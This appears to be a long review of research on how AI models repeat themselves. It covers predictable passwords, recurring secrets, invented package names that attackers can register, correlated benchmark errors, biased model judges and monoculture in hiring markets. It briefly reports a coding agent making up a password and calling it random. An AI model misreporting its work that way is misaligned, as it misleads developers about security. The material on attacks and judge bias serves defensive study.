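### Temperature and proper random generators

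Irregular also raised the temperature to 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude. The most common password still appeared in two of ten attempts, compared with all ten at temperature 0.

Temperature barely changes choices that are already nearly certain, such as the fifteenth character of the GPT-5.2 password, which had a 99.7% probability of being a "2". Even a much higher temperature would only bring the probabilities closer together, and some passwords would still be more likely than others.

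A cryptographic random generator, which every modern operating system includes, is designed to make every password equally likely. No guess is then better than any other, so the min-entropy equals the full 98 bits. A model that can run commands doesn't have to be unpredictable itself, because it can write the same command every time and the generator will return a different password.

Coding agents can run such commands, but Irregular found that they didn't always do so. It reports no counts, only which behaviour was typical:

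- Claude Code with Opus 4.5 typically let the model make up the password.
- With the newer Opus 4.6, it typically used a secure generator. Changing "generate a password" to "suggest a password" was enough to reverse this.
- Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, responded to the two wordings in the same way.
- OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used a secure generator, but several times made up a password and described it as random.

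A developer may not know that an agent has chosen a password. Irregular found that agents asked to set up a "secure" database often generated the password properly. When the request left out "secure" and then asked for an administrator account, they sometimes made up a password. In *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, Schneier (2026) considers this a problem because autonomous agents will be creating accounts. The improvement between the two Claude versions suggests that developers can train agents to use the right tool, but without counts, nobody can say how often current agents still fail to use it.

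### Whether tuning is to blame

Neither company tested a base model. Their results show that tuned models produce predictable passwords, but not that tuning made them predictable.

The nearest comparison is *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which covers random numbers picked by base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned model spread its picks less evenly than its base model did. This agrees with what West and Potts found for numbers from 0 to 10. The result might not hold for passwords, because base models learn from web pages full of example passwords and might repeat those instead of inventing new ones.

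### Model passwords in public code

Irregular searched GitHub for short fragments typical of passwords generated by Claude and Gemini. It found dozens of matches, including in test code and setup instructions.

Such a fragment is much better evidence of AI origin than a favourite word like "delves", which people also use. A random 16-character password has about a one in ten billion chance of containing any particular six-character fragment. But a fragment doesn't always identify the model, since GitGuardian found the same four-character fragment in passwords from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models.

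GitGuardian also built a statistical profile of each model's passwords, based on which character tends to follow which. Using these profiles, it identified the right model for 55% of new passwords and the right company for 65%. It then checked 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and classified 28,000 of them as AI-generated.

That is only 0.08% of the total, and GitGuardian concludes that the problem isn't widespread. It set strict thresholds and excluded the profiles of xAI's models, which resembled weak human passwords. But it gives no false alarm rate for this search, and a rate of 0.08% would have produced 28,000 flags even if no password had come from a model. Of about 8,700 code submissions containing a password that GitGuardian attributed to Anthropic's models, 41 named Claude as a co-author, which is some direct confirmation. Most submissions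 with AI-written code carry no such label, so the small number is weak evidence about the other flags.

A security team can learn from a match that a model wrote part of a system and that a password needs replacing. An attacker can learn the same things and also gets a much shorter list of passwords to try. Irregular advises companies to find and replace any passwords that a model may have generated.

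### The same secret in many applications

Models also repeat secrets that don't look random. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the web security company Invicti had several models write 20,656 complete applications. The prompts asked for production-ready software and varied the theme, programming framework and other requirements. The word "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or nearly 6%.

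Applications use secret keys for tasks such as signing the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Anyone who knows the signing key can forge a token and pose as another user, including an administrator. The generated applications also shared default logins, such as an example email address with the password "password123".

Several models produced "supersecretkey", but each model also had its own frequently repeated secrets. Invicti thinks the models learned these secrets from public code, where programmers often use placeholders and expect others to replace them, but it didn't test this explanation. Because the prompts varied widely, the test shows that a secret can recur across very different projects, which Irregular's single prompt couldn't show. The 6% isn't an estimate for live websites, because nobody put these applications into use and a careful developer would replace the secrets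 first.

Invicti has added the repeated secrets and logins to its commercial scanner, which tries them on customers' websites and reports any that work. This check is possible only because the models generate the same ones repeatedly.

Other security flaws may recur in the same way. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that knowing which model wrote an application helps predict its weaknesses. They identified the weaknesses with automatic code scanners and checked a sample by hand. But when a researcher at Invicti examined a few dozen of the most serious alerts from such scanners, only a handful were real.

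### Packages that don't exist

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Model output sometimes includes instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails. But almost anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker has registered that name, the programmer's computer installs the attacker's code.

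Registering invented package names is a practical attack only if the names recur. Suppose 50,000 developers each receive an invented name. If every name is different, an attacker has almost no chance of guessing one, and registering it would reach only one developer. If 10% of the developers receive the same name, registering it could reach 5,000 of them.

In an early experiment described in Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which package names they repeatedly invented. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of those names, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Download counts can include automated copying and scanning, so the number of developers who downloaded it was probably below 30,000.

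Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, carried out the first large study. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and collected 2.23 million package names. Of these, 19.7% didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open ones.

To measure recurrence, they took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times.

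| How often the same name came back | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| In all ten repeats | 43% |
| In some of them | 18% |
| In none | 39% |

For many of these names, anyone who sends the same request to the same model is therefore likely to get the same wrong answer. The percentages apply to requests that had already produced an error once, and they come from four models and Python code only.

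Changing the sampling settings didn't stop models from inventing package names. Higher temperatures made them invent more, and the rate rose steeply for OpenAI's models at temperatures above 1. Excluding unlikely tokens also increased the rate slightly on average. A recurring invented name is often the model's most likely answer, so settings that favour likely answers don't remove it.

Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned one of the DeepSeek models on answers that contained only real packages. This cut its rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a test of short programming tasks fell from 51% to 25%. Giving the model a list of relevant real packages with each request, without retraining, lowered the rate of invented names only to 12.2%.

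Checking that a package name exists gives only limited protection. The check catches unregistered names, which are harmless anyway, but misses names an attacker has already registered.

### Invented names in 2026

Leading models now invent fewer package names than most models did in 2024, but no fewer than the best models of that year. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned didn't exist, and the open DeepSeek model was no longer worse than the commercial ones. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov took names only from the code and installation commands, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the required packages. The prompts may also have been in the models' training data,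 which would lower the rates.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight open models, and about a quarter of the Python packages they recommended didn't exist.

A model may also accept a false package name from a user. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a nonexistent package as real when a request named it. The largest model gave a command to install the package and made up instructions for using it. A tutorial that names a nonexistent package could therefore mislead users of many assistants, though this result doesn't show which names models invent on their own.

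Churilov found 104 invented package names that all five models produced. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but made up 42% of all occurrences. In the 2024 study, 81% of invented names had come from only one of the 16 models, which suggested that each model mostly made its own mistakes. Churilov asked each question only once per model, so the study gives no new figure for how often one model repeats itself.

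As with passwords, the most common answers matter more than the number of different ones. An attacker who registered one shared name could reach users of several companies' models. About half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that others come from web pages that refer to a package by an informal name, or from models following naming conventions too far. The study didn't test these explanations or include base models.

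People registered only 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Some of the other registrations may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

The list of shared names became public by mistake in April 2026, so Churilov could test whether publication attracts attackers. Someone registered one of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. With so few listed names, the test could have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

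Registries can use the same repetition for defence by blocking names that models often invent. PyPI already keeps a list of prohibited names. After Churilov sent PyPI an earlier version of the list of shared names, its security team replied that existing rules still left 41 of them open to registration. Blocking a short list of shared names could remove much of the risk, which would be impossible if every model invented a new name each time.

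## Benchmark tests: do models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often get the same questions wrong, and often choose the same wrong answer. A vote among several models therefore catches fewer errors than it would if they failed independently. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from similarity between the models and how much from questions that are hard for any system. The 104 package names that five models all invented are one kind of shared mistake. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, let researchers look for other kinds across hundreds of models.

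### Why agreement is not enough

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. If each gets 90% of questions right and their mistakes are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. Raw agreement therefore rises with accuracy, even when the models' mistakes are independent.

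Correlated errors make it less useful to combine models. The cost is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates, where correlation means that the models tend to err in the same direction on the same cases. Suppose *n* models each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big(n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\big)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

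With five models, the variance of the average is 0.2σ² if the errors are independent and 0.68σ² if ρ = 0.6. Averaging five models with that correlation reduces the variance about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.6σ². If the models also share a bias, such as overestimating every price by 10%, averaging doesn't reduce it.

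### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of accuracy by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results, Stanford's Helm and one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
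|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The expected figures differ because Helm's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten. Nearly every pair of models matched more often than random picking would predict. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for policymakers, repeats the 60% without the 33% expected from random picking. It also applies the 60% to all 350-plus models, although the figure comes from the 71 on Helm. The 60% isn't a correlation, so it can't be used as ρ in the variance formula.

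Random picking is a weak baseline, because test writers include wrong options that look right. If one of the three wrong options attracts about 75% of wrong answers, two independent models will choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. Helm's average could therefore arise without any special link between the models. But it would still matter whether those options mislead people too, or only language models.

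Kim and colleagues then estimated which traits make two models' errors match. On Hugging Face, errors matched about 7 percentage points more often in pairs from the same company than in other pairs, and about 8 points more often in pairs with the same basic architecture. Errors also matched more often in models of similar size. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points.

Accuracy mattered more on Helm than on Hugging Face. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both missed, while two that were each one standard deviation above average did so on about 74%. On Hugging Face, the rise was from 40% to 45%. More accurate models may be learning more of the same falsehoods, but they also make fewer easy mistakes. More of their remaining errors may be on trick questions, or on questions where the answer key is wrong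 and every good model is marked down for the same correct answer.

These traits explain only 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. Some matches have no obvious cause. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

### A simulated hiring market

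To study how such overlap could affect hiring, Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each used those scores to interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description.

If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model chosen at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people and 75% would get none. Choosing all the models from one company, or the latest model from each of five companies, excluded slightly more people than a random mix did.

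The 20% doesn't measure unfair rejections, because some applicants may suit the job badly, and careful human recruiters would also agree about many of them. Comparing the models with firms that choose at random shows how much the models agree, but not whether they agree more than they should.

A second simulation let each of 30 firms hire one person and let applicants choose between offers. Since there are only 30 jobs, this changes who gets a job more than how many people do. The researchers had rated the résumés of a smaller group of applicants by hand. In that group, the applicants with the highest ratings were less likely to be hired when all firms used the same model than under the other arrangements that used models. The latest models gave firms the best results because each was more accurate, although their errors were more alike than those of a random mix of models.

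Applicants who found a job did better when all firms used one model, because the people it favoured got several offers and could take the one they liked most. Using one model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications, since firms tended to make the same decision about each applicant. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

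### More capable models and model judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their measure compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

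A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. In a test with only right and wrong answers, the expected agreement between two models with 90% accuracy is 0.82, so an observed agreement of 0.91 would score 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

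Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of hard questions, similarity between models rose with accuracy. Comparing only models from different developers makes it less likely that the trend comes from one company releasing many versions of the same model.

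Similar mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. A judge model without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, less accurate models scored too high, especially if they came from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because they lost points wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

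Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on free-form answers from 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (41% against 51%). Across all nine judges, the average correlation between the judges' scores and their similarity to the models was 0.84. Much of this was because more accurate models are also more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

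So choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee an independent check. Shared mistakes would be enough to produce this result, even if the judge didn't recognise or prefer a familiar style. Goel and colleagues note that proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

### Programs that fail the same tests

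Engineers sometimes write several versions of a critical program and let them vote, so that a fault in one version can't do harm alone. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether programs written by language models fail on different inputs. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on harder tests.

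If two programs independently fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests, they would both fail $F_iF_j/T$ tests on average. For example, programs that fail 4 and 5 of 20 tests should share one failure. Significantly more shared failures than this formula predicts occurred in 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

Voting raised the share of fully correct results only slightly, from 88% for single programs to 90% with three and 91% with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When one model wrote all the programs, those shares were only 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language helped much less than changing the model, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Even the best pair of models, at 97%, did no better than its stronger member, GPT-OSS, which scored 98% alone.

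The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Programs can therefore share a mistake even when their test results differ.

These results conflict in one respect with those from multiple-choice questions, because the stronger models' programs failed in ways less like other models' programs. This may be because the weaker models shared simple faults that the stronger ones avoided, such as methods too slow for large inputs. Of 254 programs with one such fault, 209 came from four models. There are also far more ways to get a program wrong than a question with four options. The claim that better models make more similar mistakes may therefore hold for multiple-choice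 questions but not for code.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program for a missile-defence task. The human-written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and obtained 48 programs that passed the entrance test. When they ran these programs on a million random inputs, two or more failed on 429 of them, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

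Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The task asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. The human programmers had also shared errors, largely in geometry, so shared errors are not unique to AI. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents' errors overlap more than people's.

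Voting still helped here, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the benefit came from outvoting one program that produced 56% of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same fault outvote a correct third.

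### Forecasts of real events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

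That conclusion is too strong, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick numbers independently without reading the questions, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is

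$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}=0.86$$

Two forecasters with nothing in common would therefore have a higher correlation than the models did. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier work on other questions. The résumé study has a similar weakness, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from both models' scores. They found a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies.

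The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault, because all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place. The website's human forecasters were much more accurate as a group. Their mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. On 179 questions that were open at the time, human forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but this could be because they were moving towards the true outcome. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence.

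### Allowing for hard questions

Most of these studies compare models with a baseline in which every question is equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this choice can produce much of the apparent excess agreement. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent and all questions are equally hard, both should be wrong on about 40. A researcher who finds 90 shared errors would report an excess of 50. Now suppose 500 of the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and each model misses 40% of the other 500. Independent errors would then overlap on 16% of the hard questions, or about 80, and the excess would be only 10.

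Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which goes back to work on human programmers. If $b(x)$ and $t(x)$ are two systems' chances of failing on case *x*, the chance that both fail on a random case is

$$\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

In the example, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the covariance is also 0.04, which gives the 80 shared errors. The covariance is positive whenever the same cases are hard for both systems, even if neither has copied from the other.

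Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the leaderboards with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. The chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for wrong options that tempt many models. They then checked whether two models still succeeded and failed together more than the formula predicted.

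On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, it shrank but did not disappear. Goel and colleagues had earlier concluded that difficulty was not a major cause, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' correction is more thorough because it estimates a separate difficulty for every option.

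The correction can also hide real similarity, because it infers each question's difficulty from the models' own failures. If all the models were copies of one another, every question would look either trivial or impossible, and the method would find no excess similarity. Jo and colleagues saw something similar when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which appeared almost unrelated. Adding other companies' models revealed the similarity among OpenAI's, because a question that only OpenAI's models missed no longer looked hard for every model.

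The choice of models can also have the opposite effect. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker pattern remained when that model was removed.

Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline can account for every shared error if it allows each question enough hidden properties of its own. They therefore advise researchers to decide in advance which causes of agreement are ordinary, to include varied models and questions, and to report whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. On Hugging Face, the remaining similarity was more closely associated with developers and model families than with subjects such as mathematics, so they conclude that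 some of it is real. For Helm, they can't tell whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

The same objection applies to the program tests. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately, but tests within each group still vary in difficulty. Ron and colleagues used a baseline that did not account for difficulty, and traced most of the shared failures to a few hard parts of the specification.

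When a company relies on several models to check one another, shared failures do the same damage whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a blind spot, adding one that was developed differently could help, but if the case is hard for any system, the company may need a clearer specification or a different kind of check. Deliberate attacks can also cause shared failures, since some hostile inputs found on one model also work on others.

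### Whether tuning makes errors more alike

None of these tests shows that preference tuning causes shared mistakes. They mostly compare finished models, which differ in training text, size and tuning. The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who found that similarity rose more strongly with capability among instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning usually includes SFT, often followed by preference tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

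Tuning can also make related models differ. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares the preferences of eight models across 15 outcomes. Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1 share a base model but were tuned differently, and their preferences had a correlation of only 0.05. Llama's preferences were closer to those of models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.57. These are rough estimates because they rest on only 15 outcomes, and they compare stated preferences rather than mistakes. On factual questions, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture did make more similar errors.

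The voting tests by Karouzos and colleagues used repeated attempts by one model, so they suggest that a tuned model can repeat its own mistakes more often, but not that two companies' models come to share them. Researchers could test this more directly with the saved copies of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 that Qiu and colleagues used to compare open-ended answers. They could give both model lines the same questions after each training stage and measure whether their errors overlap more after preference tuning, using difficulty estimates from a wide range of other models.

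## Models of markets and hiring: when shared algorithms harm the whole system

When competing firms adopt the same accurate algorithm, each firm's choice can be sensible even though the market makes worse decisions overall. In most worked examples the loss is small. Theorists disagree about whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work or only changes who is shut out. Benchmarks measure how often models make the same mistakes, but the damage depends on how firms then compete for the same applicants or trade in the same market.

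### A better algorithm and a worse result

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each applicant has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rely on its own recruiter, who ranks applicants independently of the other firm's recruiter, or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list still available.

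Suppose there are three applicants, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each recruiter ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study. In this model, each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.

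| This firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 61.8 each. They would get 62.1 each if both kept their recruiters. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

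The loss comes from the second hire. If the algorithm ranks the best applicant last, both firms miss that person, but if the first firm's recruiter makes the same mistake, the second firm's recruiter still judges the applicants independently. In this example, the best applicant goes without a job 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can occur at any level of recruiter accuracy, given two conditions. The first is that the firm that hires second does better with a fresh ranking than with the one its rival used, if the two are equally accurate. The second is that a firm gains when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then leaves better people behind. Under the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm will adopt it only if it is somewhat more accurate than a recruiter.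 At the accuracy where the firm would earn the same with either, suppose it uses its recruiter. Under the second condition, it would earn more if its rival also switched to a recruiter, so both firms would be better off without the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, and then each firm strictly prefers to use it.

The range in which this happens can be narrow. In the example above, the algorithm has to rank the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it were less accurate, the firms wouldn't both adopt it, and if it were more accurate, both would gain. Most of the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are small. With three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551, and in a case with normally distributed errors the loss was about 4%. Under another standard ranking model, Plackett–Luce,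 a fresh ranking is no better than the old one, so sharing an algorithm causes no loss. But if some workers are worth less than their wages, the paradox can turn the total value from positive to negative.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when every firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the people hired are worth in total at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. The proof considers the people each firm would hire under the best arrangement. If rivals have already hired those who make up at least half of the value, the guarantee holds. Otherwise, most of the value is still available, and firms could get it by switching rankings, so if no firm wants to switch, they must already be getting at least that much.

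A guarantee of one half is weak, since a labour market that lost 40% of its value would still satisfy it. It also holds only if no applicant has a negative value and each ranking is more likely than not to put any two applicants in the right order. If rankings are badly biased, the loss has no limit.

### Rejected by every employer

A shared algorithm may also harm the people it is used to judge. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. It becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because a person can then lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. They call this systemic exclusion.

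Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same algorithm and cutoff, they reject the same 30%.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by dividing the observed rate of rejection by everyone by the rate that independent decisions would produce:

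$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ decisions fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{decision } i \text{ fails})}$$

In the example, *H* is 1 for the independent employers and about 51,000 for those that share an algorithm. But a high value doesn't prove that employers share anything. Suppose half of the good applicants have unusual CVs, and each employer independently rejects 60% of them and none of the other half. Each employer still rejects 30% overall, but all ten now reject about 3 in 1,000 of the same applicants, and *H* is about 500. Hard questions cause the same problem in benchmark tests.

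To test whether shared components cause shared failures, Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of simple models on credit records and US census data. The models in each set learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same size. Sharing the records generally made the models fail the same people more often, although accuracy was nearly identical either way. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compares only racial groups could miss it.

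Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In a test on photographs of faces, models built on the same pretrained model failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that broad pretraining kept the models from learning quirks of the small face dataset. None of these experiments involved real hiring decisions.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service, as do eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. But a supplier can adjust its product for each client, and employers can combine its scores with other information, so these figures don't show that the employers reject the same people.

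### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. They mainly object that calculations of how many people are excluded compare markets with different numbers of jobs. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the hiring paradox.

Suppose the ten employers choose from 1,000 good applicants. If each independently makes offers to 700 of them, nearly all 1,000 get at least one offer, and the employers hire about 1,000 people. If they share an algorithm, the same 700 people get all the offers, and the employers hire 700. If there are only 700 jobs, however, 300 applicants will go without one under either system.

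A smaller case shows that an individual's risk of going unhired can also be the same whether firms share a ranking or use separate ones. Two firms hire one person each, in turn, from three applicants. With a shared ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given applicant comes last and goes unhired in two of them. With separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs of orders, and the same applicant goes unhired in twelve. If all the possibilities in each case are equally likely, the risk is one third either way.

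Critics also worry that a shared algorithm could exclude a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing makes this more likely if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, because separate algorithms might be biased against different groups. If no algorithm is that biased, only separate rankings can exclude a whole group. For example, an applicant whom every firm ranks second can go without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

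A shared algorithm also doesn't necessarily exclude the same people year after year. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three applicants A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire the same two people and B still has no job. If the firms share a ranking, the applicant ranked last is the one left without a job, so a change in who is last always changes who is excluded.

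This argument is strong for jobs but weaker for interviews. One applicant can take interview slots at many firms, so a shared algorithm can reduce the number of people who get any interview, as it did in Kim and colleagues' résumé simulation. Creel regards consideration by a human as an opportunity in its own right. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that it may provide practice or encouragement.

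The argument also requires a limited number of places, each of which only one person can take. Hedden and Raghavan think this roughly describes college admissions and lending, but not film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Software security doesn't meet this condition, because if a model gives thousands of developers the same weak password, one developer's having it doesn't protect another.

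### Who gains and who loses

If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who gets them. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which applicants have their own preferences among firms. Each firm estimates an applicant's true value with some random error and makes an offer if the estimate exceeds a cutoff. Applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that fills every job.

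Firms that share an algorithm all use the same score for an applicant. If they assess applicants separately instead, each applicant gets several scores and is hired if the highest one is above the cutoff. The cutoff is higher in this case because the extra chances would otherwise produce too many hires.

The next table shows the model's results for 25 firms with enough jobs for half of the applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors from −0.5 to 0.5.

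| Applicant's true rank | Shared algorithm: job at favourite firm | Separate assessments: job at favourite firm | Separate assessments: any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 80% | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 50th percentile | 50% | 4% | 62% |
| 20th percentile | 20% | 0% | 0% |

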